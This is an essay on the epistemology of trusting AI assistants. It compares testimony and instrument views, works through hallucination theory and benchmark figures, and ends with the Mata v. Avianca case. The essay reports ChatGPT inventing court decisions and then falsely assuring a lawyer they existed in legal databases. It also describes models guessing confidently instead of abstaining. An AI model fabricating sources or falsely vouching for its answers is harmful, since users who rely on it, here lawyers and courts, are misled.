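Anna-Sara Malmgren objected in 2006 to the claim about perception. The reader believes the theorem because she takes the printout to state it, and she learned what the printout states by looking at it. If she discovered that she had misread a symbol, she would lose her warrant for the theorem, which suggests that her eyesight supplied some of that warrant. This is a serious problem for the claim that her knowledge is a priori, but it leaves the default right to believe largely intact, since people may also have a default right to trust their eyes.

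Critics can also attack the step from rationality to truth. A rational source will mislead you when that suits its purposes, so its rationality alone seems to be a guide only to what it wants you to believe. Whether a lie needs more explanation than the truth surely depends on the setting. (Whether hearers in general need positive reasons to trust speakers is a wider dispute.)

For AI assistants, the weakest step is from intelligibility to rational backing. Appel and Haken reasoned about maps and wrote a program whose results would be correct if it ran as intended, so their reasoning supported the truth of the printout as well as its wording. A language model's sentences make sense because of the people who wrote its training text, but those people may have done nothing to make a particular sentence true. "The labourer started on a Tuesday" is as intelligible as "The bridge opened in 1890",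 though the model may have no information about the labourer. Intelligibility was better evidence that someone had thought about the matter when only people, and programs they had built for the purpose, produced sentences.

A defender of Burge can reply that the default right still holds, and that knowing how language models work is a defeater for those who know it. This would give an uninformed user more warrant than an informed one. Defeaters often have this perverse-sounding effect. Bradley, for example, could learn about the badger from Millicent partly because he hadn't heard what her surgeon told her. But Burge's principle would then give warrant mainly to users who do not know what they are talking to.

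### Grounds for believing a thermometer

A thermometer doesn't produce sentences, but you can reasonably believe its reading when you have grounds to think that it tracks the temperature. Ernest Sosa's account of instruments requires the device to be reliable and the user to have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as its past successes or the recommendation of someone who has used it. Sosa also treats language as an instrument that gives us access to other minds, so on his view taking someone's word involves trusting an instrument. Burge does nearly the reverse, extending the model of a conversation to a machine.

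Sanford Goldberg draws the line between the two by the source of the belief. As Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, reports, Goldberg defines an instrument-based belief as one that a person forms by relying on an instrument's output, and a testimony-based belief as one that she forms by relying on another speaker's testimony. A speaker must be someone we can assess as rational and responsible. When a computer gives out false information, Goldberg says, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, but not the computer. By this test the printed proof gives its reader an instrument-based belief, although it consists of sentences. (It is a further question whether anything can assert without being answerable for what it asserts. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only where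 people accept responsibility for them.)

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, also treats assistants as instruments. He argues that generative AI is more like a thermometer than a liar, because a liar can present information he believes to be false, whereas a system that doesn't understand its output can't believe it to be either true or false. He then argues that it is a bad instrument, even if it is usually right. Suppose a parachute opens 99 per cent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it, because it could so easily have failed. Knowledge has a similar requirement. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certain to be right, but she doesn't know it has lost until she reads the result in a respectable newspaper. Pritchard thinks an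 assistant's true answers are like her guess, since a system indifferent to truth could easily have produced something false. A user can still gain knowledge with its help, but only if she has independent support for its answers.

This argument treats generative AI as a single source. Horvath's point about how finely to divide ways of forming beliefs applies here too, because asking an assistant about a famous bridge may be safe even if asking it about an obscure labourer is not. Pritchard can answer that the errors turn up in surprising places, so a user cannot easily tell which kind of question she is asking. But that is a claim about how errors are distributed, which an analysis of the word "trust" cannot establish.

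### New categories for conversational AI

Freiman thinks that an assistant's answer fits neither the category of instrument reading nor that of testimony. The usual accounts of instruments assess the device and the user's perception of it. A fuel gauge shows half full because the amount of fuel causes it to, and there is little else to examine. An assistant's answer has content in words, which a user can examine for bias or contradiction. Accounts of testimony do cover such content, but they generally assume a speaker who intends to testify, bears responsibility for what she says and can be trusted in the sense that allows for betrayal. Freiman also rejects the idea that an assistant delivers the collective testimony of everyone whose writing went into its training, because those writers did not intend to testify to anything the assistant now produces.

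Christopher Green argued that machines can testify. He reasoned that a belief from a machine can have the same content and epistemic status as one from a person, and that the hearer uses the same abilities to form it and has the same experience, so a separate category is unnecessary. Freiman replies that this would credit machines with intentions and the other marks of human agency. The reply is not very strong, because it assumes that testimony requires those things, which a philosopher who thinks machines can testify will presumably deny.

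Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs acquired from a non-human source in natural language. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, points out that the proposal gives no conditions under which such a belief would be justified or count as knowledge. The user with the worksheet can therefore classify her belief about the bridge correctly without knowing whether she should hold it.

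Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, sets three conditions for what he calls AI-testimony. The output must state a proposition or allow the user to infer one. An AI must have generated it and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved. Receiving it must also be like receiving the same thing from a human being. This likeness is a matter of degree, since a talking humanoid robot resembles a person more than a chat window does. A phone that reads out a text message from your brother delivers his testimony, not AI-testimony. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads doesn't deliver AI-testimony either, because people composed the instruction in advance. But a virtual assistant does deliver AI-testimony when it looks up the latest number of vaccine doses in a database and reports it,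 because nobody had thought of that sentence beforehand.

On Freiman's definition, a person obtains knowledge by AI-testimony when the three conditions are met and the proposition is true. Read literally, this is much too generous. The user who hears "Tuesday" about the labourer meets every condition, so she would know the day even though the assistant was right by luck. The definition could be read more charitably as identifying a way people get knowledge, with the question of when it works left to another theory. But then AI-testimony has the same gap as technology-based belief. The third condition is also an odd guide to warrant, since a warmer voice doesn't make an assistant's dates more accurate.

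Iizuka focuses on the user rather than the machine. A user who believes just what an output states regards its source as a testifier, but if she infers something else from the output, she regards the source as an instrument. The same person can do either with the same assistant, and can even treat a human being as an instrument. For example, a man whose colour vision is systematically inverted might sincerely report that the clear sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him for some time can learn from this report that the sky is blue.

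This leads Iizuka to correct Sosa. A clock that is always ten minutes fast shows the wrong time, but someone who knows about the error can still learn the right time from it. She could learn nothing from a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. An instrument therefore needs to be stable, meaning that its output varies in a constant way with the facts, and its user needs a proper belief in its stability and a reliable method of interpreting it. Iizuka gives a practical example from translation, in which ChatGPT sometimes rendered the philosophical term "defeat" with a Japanese word for losing a contest. A translator who had noticed this pattern could replace the word and get a good translation.

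Iizuka also asks how well a user could do if she took answers at face value but had some ability to filter out the bad ones. Let *a* be the probability that an answer is true. Let *b* be the probability that the user judges it correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an answer she accepts is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

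If an assistant is right 60 per cent of the time and a user judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, this comes to 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93 per cent. A user whose judgement is no better than a coin toss gets 60 per cent, the same as if she believed everything. So a mediocre source can be useful to a discerning hearer. But the result depends heavily on *b*, and Iizuka admits that nobody can simply assume that *b* is high. People learned to detect falsehood by dealing with other people, and a program may not give the same signs.

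Iizuka's taxonomy describes what users do better than Freiman's categories and tells them what they need, but it has trouble with one ordinary kind of user. Suppose someone has tested an assistant on two hundred dates of famous bridges, found it right every time, and now believes its answer "1890" exactly as stated. Because she takes the answer at face value, Iizuka's rule classes her belief as one formed by regarding the assistant as a testifier. Yet her grounds are the ones she would have for trusting a thermometer. Whether someone alters an output before believing it is a separate question from what entitles her to rely on it.

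### Make-believe speakers and fake testimony

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, asks the prior question of whether a chatbot's output means anything. Several leading theories of meaning imply that it does not. Some require words to have the right causal links to the things they refer to. Others require the speaker to have intentions or to follow conventions, and following a convention involves being able to do otherwise. If any of these theories is right, Burge's argument does not apply to the output, because it has no content for a hearer to accept.

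Mallory accepts that the output is literally meaningless but denies that users are therefore deluded. They are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. Some such games are meant to convey facts about the real world. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where Crotone is. Mallory thinks a pocket calculator works in much the same way. We treat the numerals it displays as answers to our questions, even though it doesn't know them, and we learn sums from it because its outputs reliably match the correct results. A user who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" can likewise gain knowledge.

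An obvious worry is that the user with the worksheet doesn't seem to be pretending. Mallory allows that some people mistakenly believe they are talking to someone. But it would be strange if the user's warrant for "1890" depended on whether she was pretending or mistaken, when the answer and the process behind it are the same. Mallory separates the question of pretence from that of trust, and says that how far to trust a chatbot depends on details such as its architecture and training data.

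Elizabeth Fricker agrees that a machine's speech lacks something, but she thinks the missing element is the act of communication. Her talk *Real and Fake Testimony* (2023) took one person telling another something face to face as the central case of testimony. Letters, broadcasts and anonymous web pages are further from that case but still originate with human beings. On her account, the output of Siri or ChatGPT is fake testimony, which does what its creators want by mimicking an intentional act of communication. She then asked whether this difference in kind affects how people can learn from such output.

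Fricker had already addressed the simplest cases in 2015. She classed automated railway station announcements as fake testimony too, but held that a passenger who discovers that a machine produces them does not lose her basis for believing them. This seems right, and it shows that fake testimony can be an excellent source of knowledge. But her conclusion does not automatically apply to assistants. The passenger can assume that the railway set up the announcements to report its own trains, whereas nobody set up an assistant to report on the labourer. Both cases depend on whether someone has arranged for the words to match the facts, and a fake testifier may or may not differ from a real one in this respect.

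### What people's habits can show

Petruzella (2025) argues in *The Inconsistency Critique* that most users already treat AI assistants' answers as testimony. Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker distinguished informants, whom we engage with as speakers, from mere sources of information, such as thermometers. Users treat an assistant as an informant when they argue with its claims, accept its corrections and get annoyed when it is evasive. But when an assistant says something about itself, such as that it finds a problem interesting, people tend to dismiss the statement without considering it. Petruzella thinks this looks more like prejudice than caution. If training on human text makes a model's statements about feelings worthless, it should also make its statements about the Battle of Hastings worthless.

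The exception covers only an assistant's reports of feelings and conscious experience. As Petruzella notes, people do take some other self-descriptions seriously, such as an assistant's statement that it is uncertain or has no access to current news.

A good reply to the comparison with Hastings is that historians who examined evidence about the battle had some influence on what the model now produces, whereas writers who described their feelings were describing human feelings, not the model's. Petruzella answers that human reports of pain don't depend on a chain of outside evidence either, and that we trust a model's answers about history mainly because we can check them. Both points are fair, but neither gives us a reason to think that a model's reports track its own states. It is also consistent to trust an instrument for one thing and not another, as we trust a thermometer for temperature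 but not for humidity.

A more limited criticism still applies to the many people who dismiss a model's claim to have feelings as a product of training but accept its denial at face value. Training shapes both, so if it discredits the claim, it also discredits the denial.

The habits show only that users find it natural to treat assistants as speakers, not that assistants are speakers or that users' beliefs are warranted. Petruzella's evidence comes largely from introspection and from the design of the products. Companies build these products to apologise and converse, so some of the habits may just reflect the design. Petruzella also says that either the practice is genuinely testimonial or it is an elaborate pretence, in which case we should ask why we keep it up. Mallory can answer that some pretences are a convenient way of finding things out.

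### Evidence and defeaters under each classification

The choice of classification affects what the user with the worksheet needs before she believes "1890", and what should make her stop believing it.

| How she classes the answer | What evidence she needs | What defeats her warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony with Burge's default right | None beyond understanding it | Reason to think it false, or to doubt that anything rational stands behind it |
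| Instrument reading that she takes as it stands | Grounds to think that answers to such questions track the facts | Errors on similar questions, or a change to the system |
| Instrument reading that she corrects | Knowledge of its regular errors and how to adjust for them | Signs that the errors are not regular |
| Technology-based belief or AI-testimony | Not specified | Not specified, though faults in the data or algorithms are natural candidates |
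| A move in a game of make-believe | Grounds to think that moves of this kind match the world | Signs that they do not match |

Suppose a user learns that the assistant has no beliefs. She loses her reason for trusting it as she would trust a friend, but she can still rely on it as an instrument, since that never required it to have beliefs. Suppose instead that the company replaced the underlying model overnight. A friend is still the same person the next day, but the user's two hundred successful tests were of a different system, and she may need to repeat some of them. Or suppose that the assistant always gives temperatures in Fahrenheit and labels them Celsius. A user who takes its word should stop believing it about the weather, while one who knows about the fault can convert the figures and keep using it.

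Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests a way to use the older literature without settling what assistants are. Bell proposes that philosophers reason about an assistant as if it were a human testifier, as scientists reason about one system by analogy with another, and use words like "testimony" only within the analogy. This is sensible as long as one checks that the resemblance holds on the point at issue. A human expert's record on a subject is evidence about her next answer, and so is an assistant's if the system hasn't changed. A human expert's sincerity is also evidence, but an assistant's polite admission of an error gives the user no reason to believe the next date it supplies.

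## A little-known person's birthday: what warrant remains when a fact is recalled from training

A user who has seen an assistant answer two hundred questions about famous bridges correctly has good grounds for believing its next answer about one, but much weaker grounds for believing what it recalls about someone few people have written about. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

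Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. A user who asked only once would have seen one date in the right format, with no sign that the model might give a different one next time. Asking again would have given her a defeater, since at most one of three different birthdays can be right. Agreement between the answers would have been less informative, because a model can repeat the same wrong date every time if enough of its training text contains it.

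### Why rare facts go wrong

Some false birthdays come from errors in the training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that even a model pretrained only on true statements should be expected to produce false ones. Their argument connects generating valid statements with recognising them. If the training text doesn't contain enough information to tell a true birthday from a false one, a model that has learned to write like that text will write false birthdays.

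The plausible statements on a subject can be divided into V valid ones, including "I don't know", and E errors. Suppose half the items on a test are valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and the other half are random errors. A pretrained model can take this test without further training because it already assigns a probability to every statement. We can count the model as accepting a statement if that probability is above 1/E and rejecting it otherwise.

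Suppose the model accepts a fraction *s* of the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/E, so together they have a probability above *s*, and the model will generate one of them at least that often. Suppose it also rejects valid statements that make up a fraction *m* of real text. If the total probability it gives to rejected statements matches their share of real text, that total is at least *m*. But the valid statements among them can account for no more than V/E, since there are at most V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest of the probability must belong to errors. The model's failure rate on the test is (*s* + *m*)/2, because each half of the test contributes half the items. Putting these together gives

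error rate ≥ 2 × (failure rate on the test) − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the text. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small, because a model with a large gap could lower its training penalty just by rescaling those probabilities.

Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over the year. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It is right to reject every date except the true one, which makes its failure rate one half. There are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", so V/E is 2/364 and the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.5 per cent. The actual rate is 364 in 365, or 99.7 per cent. The model makes these errors without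 malfunctioning, because it has learned that a date usually follows a question about a birthday but has no information about which date.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, gave a lower bound on errors that depends on the type of fact. The bound is based on an estimate by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of the records are of species she has seen only once, Turing's estimate of the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent. Likewise, if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

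Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With N training examples, the error rate is, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, no lower than

(share of facts seen once) − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With a billion examples and a share of 20 per cent, the bound is just under 19 per cent if δ is zero. With a million examples it is only about 8 per cent, so it is informative mainly for large bodies of text. The once-mentioned birthdays are used to estimate how many birthdays the text leaves out, and the bound doesn't imply that the model gets the once-mentioned ones wrong. It also assumes that people ask about each subject as often as the training text mentions it, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors.

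The theorem for birthdays applies only to arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. Models rarely misspell words, because they can learn spelling patterns, and they seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many writers mention it. Models can also fail on questions whose answers can be worked out. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it wrongly answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model, got the right answer by first spelling the word out. More reasoning helps with such questions, but it can't supply a birthday that the training text omitted.

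### Why assistants answer anyway

These results concern pretrained models, and an assistant has had further training. It is easy to build a program that never hallucinates. It could use a calculator and a list of questions with correct answers, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Pretraining doesn't produce such a program because it would imitate human text poorly, but later training could make an assistant more like it.

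A model also has some information about how reliable its answers are, which later training could use. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the probabilities it gave to its answers matched how often they were right, though the match was worse afterwards. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's internal activity carries some information about whether its answer is correct. So a model may state a birthday despite having usable signs that it is a guess.

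Their explanation is that developers optimise assistants for tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under this scheme a random birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point and abstaining has none, so abstaining is never the best policy. They propose changing the scoring to penalise wrong answers. The mathematics is trivial and correct. But how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from the pursuit of test scores depends on how companies train their models, and a list of tests is only indirect evidence about that.

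### What training keeps and what it loses

Kalai and colleagues also asked three assistants for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. ChatGPT came closest, naming the right university and missing the year by one, but it gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" instead of *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. Its answer matches the real title in field and style but gets wrong the details a reader would need to find the dissertation in a library.

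Reynolds predicts that this will be a general pattern. He argues that a model trained on text inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". What people have told one another shapes the model's answers, but the model does not take responsibility for those answers as a speaker would. He expects training to preserve the general patterns of what people say more consistently than the identity of their sources, the provenance of their claims and the defeaters for those claims. He also expects it to lose exact quotations, identifiers and lists of authors, which people rely on to correct one another.

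The loss of defeaters is perhaps the most serious of these. Suppose a local newspaper prints the wrong birthday for a councillor, twenty websites copy it, and the newspaper then publishes a correction. Someone who reads the correction can discount all twenty copies, because she can see where they got the date. In pretraining, the correction is one passage against twenty, and the newspaper's retraction doesn't cause the copies to be given less weight. A large model may also learn that there was a correction, but this won't necessarily affect its answer when someone asks for the councillor's birthday.

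Reynolds offers this as a prediction, not a measurement, and the dissertation is a single example. Kalai and colleagues' account also explains much of the pattern without a special principle about provenance. Writers restate a well-known fact many times in different words, whereas an author list or a catalogue number may appear only once. If that is the whole explanation, training loses provenance because it is rarely repeated, and widely repeated attributions should survive as well as any other fact. Reynolds accepts that particular names and sources sometimes survive. But even then the assistant recalls the source the same way it recalls the date, and the book it names may have played no part in producing the answer.

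A recalled answer can still benefit from the care of the original writers, as the date of the bridge probably does, but Reynolds makes this depend on what those writers were correcting for. A model trained on dense propaganda inherits equally persistent patterns, but from writers who revised their work to suit an audience or a party. On the chain view, the bridge and the birthday differ sharply, because the date 1890 plausibly traces back to people who knew it, while DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai can't all do so, and it may be that none does.

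Training on sequences can preserve a surprising amount when there is a pattern to recover. Reynolds discusses Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and interfering with that representation changed its predictions. Keeping track of the board helps a model predict legal moves, and it can be done from the moves alone because they completely determine the position, whereas the rest of a person's biography doesn't determine her birthday.

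### Tracing statements to training text

When developers publish their training text, researchers can try to recover some of the missing provenance. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) did this for statements that models make about themselves, such as denials that they are conscious. The study used Pythia and OLMo 2, two model families whose developers released both the training text and copies of the models saved during training. Šekrst examined 66 copies from pretraining, three later stages of OLMo 2 and about 90,000 generated passages. She also counted the relevant phrases in four bodies of training text.

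The standard denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the small set of example conversations that developers used afterwards. Such a set may contain about 0.6 billion word fragments, against 4 trillion in pretraining. Yet training on these conversations made the model speak as an AI by default, and training on preferences then suppressed its claims to be conscious. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak, the models largely returned to their earlier behaviour.

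Finding a matching sentence in the training text shows only that a model could have learned it there. Šekrst's comparison of models before and after each training stage is better evidence because it shows when the behaviour changed, though it does not identify the passage responsible for a particular answer. The comparison also suggests that an assistant's statements may not reflect the balance of what people have written, because a relatively tiny amount of chosen text can override that balance. It is less clear that this happens with the dates of bridges, since few companies have reason to choose examples about them.

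Šekrst holds that a model's statement about itself can count as evidence for what it reports only if it is about the model that produced it and is connected to the state it reports. A statement about the Forth Bridge is clearly about the bridge, so for ordinary facts the connection is the difficult part. The assistant should answer "1890" because the bridge opened that year, with a series of records and copies linking the opening to the answer. Tracing the answer back could support this connection if it led to good records, or give the user a defeater if it led to a copied mistake.

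Few users will ever have such a trace. The models in the study had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading assistants. Šekrst notes that the method cannot be applied to those assistants because their training stages are not public. For most purposes, a user has to rely on how often similar answers turn out to be right, as she would with any instrument.

### How often a stated answer is right

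*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures recall and abstention together. Each model gets 3,000 factual questions once, without multiple-choice options. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the models cannot use tools, so they must answer from what they recall from training.

Accuracy is the share of all the questions that the model answers correctly. The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly, rather than answering partially or abstaining. This is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are false. A model with 90 per cent accuracy and a hallucination rate of 50 per cent gives a wrong answer to only five questions in a hundred.

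In the autumn of 2026, models differed greatly in how often they gave a wrong answer when they failed to give a correct one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for its Gemini 4 Argon.

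These models ran at different effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model generates before it answers. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at "max" and the Google models at "high". The setting can make a considerable difference. Carbon's rate was only 4 per cent at medium effort, and with more reasoning it more often gave a wrong answer instead of not answering.

To see what this means for a user, suppose that two models each answer half of a hundred questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to 59 per cent of the other fifty, or 29.5 questions. Its stated answers are then right 50 times out of 79.5, or about 63 per cent of the time. The second gives wrong answers to 4 per cent of the other fifty, or two questions, so its stated answers are right 50 times out of 52, or about 96 per cent. In general, if *k* is the accuracy and *g* the hallucination rate, and we ignore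 partial answers, the chance that a stated answer is right is

*k* / (*k* + *g*(1 − *k*)).

The two models recall the same amount, and the difference in warrant comes entirely from when they decline to answer. Under Iizuka's formula, a discerning hearer can get good results from a mediocre source by filtering its answers. Here the model does the filtering before the hearer sees anything.

The same calculation works with real accuracies. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per hundred questions, and readers can use it to fill in figures that the company's announcements leave out. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 implies an accuracy of about 65 per cent.

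| Model and effort setting | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Share of stated answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79 | 12 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 96% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so its stated answers should be right between 76 and 86 per cent of the time, the range between Opus and Fable.

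Fable has the best net score, and Argon has the most trustworthy answers. Fable gives 31 more correct answers in every hundred but also ten more wrong ones, so it is more useful to someone who can easily check the answers, while Argon is safer for someone who will copy them straight into a worksheet. Lackey judges testimony by whether the speaker would easily have made the statement if it were false, and by that standard the last column is a better guide than accuracy.

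A low hallucination rate does not guarantee that a model's answers are reliable, however. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8 per cent, lower than Carbon's at high effort. If a model with that rate answered only five questions in a hundred correctly, it would give wrong answers to 7.6 of the other 95, and only about 40 per cent of its stated answers would be right.

Companies can make a new version of a model abstain more or less often than the last. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

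The rates depend on the questions as well as the model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15 per cent in September. By the end of October the company had dropped questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised some that were ambiguous or mistaken (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Argon's rate on this version was 4 per cent. Its stated answers were right 87 per cent of the time on the September figures, compared with 96 per cent on the October ones. Since the current test leaves out the easiest questions, all these percentages probably understate how far one can rely on a model about the Forth Bridge or Einstein's birthday.

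They also overstate how far one can rely on it about an obscure person. Suppose the fifty questions that our two models could not answer correctly all concerned people whose birthdays were missing from the training text. The first model would give 29.5 wrong dates and the second would give two. Any date from either model for these people would almost certainly be wrong, since a guess has only one chance in 365 of being right. Abstention doesn't make the remaining guesses more accurate, but it leaves fewer of them mixed in with the good answers, which the user can't tell from guesses.

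A user who has some idea how widely people have written about a subject can do part of this sorting herself. She has good reason to believe "1890" from either model. If she asks for a little-known person's birthday, she has little reason to believe a date from the first model. If the second model gives a date at all, that is some evidence that the date was in its training text.

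## The court filing with invented cases: what a user must have or check before believing

A user who cannot tell a recalled fact from a guess may ask the assistant whether its answer is true. In 2023, Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, asked ChatGPT whether a court decision it had made up was real. His client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight, and Avianca had argued that he sued too late. Castel (2023), the judge in the case, sets out his findings of fact in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*.

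Schwartz had only practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal decisions. He had never used ChatGPT but had heard about it from the press and his family, and he assumed it was "like a super search engine". He told it to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy had paused the time limit on Mata's claim, then asked for case law in support, and then for more cases. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on 1 March without reading any of the decisions it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cited decisions. The court couldn't find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On 25 April he submitted excerpts that Schwartz had obtained from ChatGPT.

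One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim about one passenger's death and turns into another passenger's complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz had looked for the full decision, failed to find it and said nothing. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

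### Asking ChatGPT about its own citations

In May, Schwartz gave the court screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case". ChatGPT replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. His first affidavit suggested that he had asked this before filing, but in June he declared that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel counted the conflicting accounts as further evidence of bad faith.

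Whenever Schwartz asked, the reply was almost worthless as evidence. How much a reply should change your mind depends on how much likelier it is if the case is real than if it is invented:

odds after the reply = odds before × (chance of the reply if real) / (chance of the reply if invented).

Suppose ChatGPT would have said "yes" about 95 per cent of real cases and 90 per cent of the cases it had invented. A "yes" then multiplies the odds that a case is real by about 1.06, which raises the probability from 50 to 51 per cent. Now suppose a database holds 98 per cent of real decisions and no invented ones. A failed search multiplies the odds by 0.02, which lowers the probability from 50 to about 2 per cent. So Schwartz's unsuccessful search for *Varghese* was much stronger evidence than ChatGPT's assurance.

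ChatGPT was probably nearly as likely to answer "yes" for an invented case as for a real one. The same parameters produced both *Varghese* and the reply, and any earlier messages that treated the case as real would have made a "yes" more likely. Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots* that ChatGPT had not consulted the databases it named and could not have done so.

Even a separate source can lose its independence. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis at first included the opinion's full text and linked its citations. Within a few days they had replaced the text with an image. If they hadn't, a later researcher might have found the invented case in the databases where ChatGPT had said it would be.

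### Filings since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the worldwide total at about 712 in December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

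The number of cases has fallen from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think the total is high, all things considered. The database can't show what share of filings contain invented material, because it includes only those that a court noticed and wrote about.

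American courts mostly apply the duties that lawyers already had. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, and for being evasive about them afterwards. Her court, a federal appeals court, had considered a special rule on generative AI but decided that existing rules were enough. She wrote that ignorance of the risk is no longer an excuse, if it ever was. Florida's Supreme Court instead amended its rules in May 2026 to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Penalties can also be heavier than a fine. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a judge who barred a lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

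Elrod notes that the problem is now often false quotations from real cases, so users have to check more than whether a cited case exists. Hicks describes a free tool that shows whether it exists, but someone still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the point.

### Reasons to trust and the right to trust

When Schwartz first believed ChatGPT, he had hardly any evidence that it was accurate. Philosophers of testimony disagree about whether a hearer needs such evidence.

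Reductionists hold that a hearer must have positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable and no undefeated defeater. These reasons must ultimately come from something other than testimony, such as the hearer's observations and memory. The view goes back at least to David Hume.

Global reductionism requires you to have reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several difficulties with this. To confirm what Alice says, you may have to rely on Bill, and then on Carly to confirm what Bill says. The general reliability of testimony is also a poor guide to particular cases, since your friends are probably better authorities on their taste in music than on politics. Assistants' reliability varies at least as much, since they are more reliable about famous bridges than about obscure birthdays.

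On the local form, you need reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Elizabeth Fricker, a leading defender of this view, says a hearer should always assess the speaker. DuVall illustrates Fricker's method in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026) with the example of a friend who says she has seen flying saucers. You consider whether she is joking, has lost her mind or really saw them, and you trust her only if the best explanation of her words is that she is sincere and competent.

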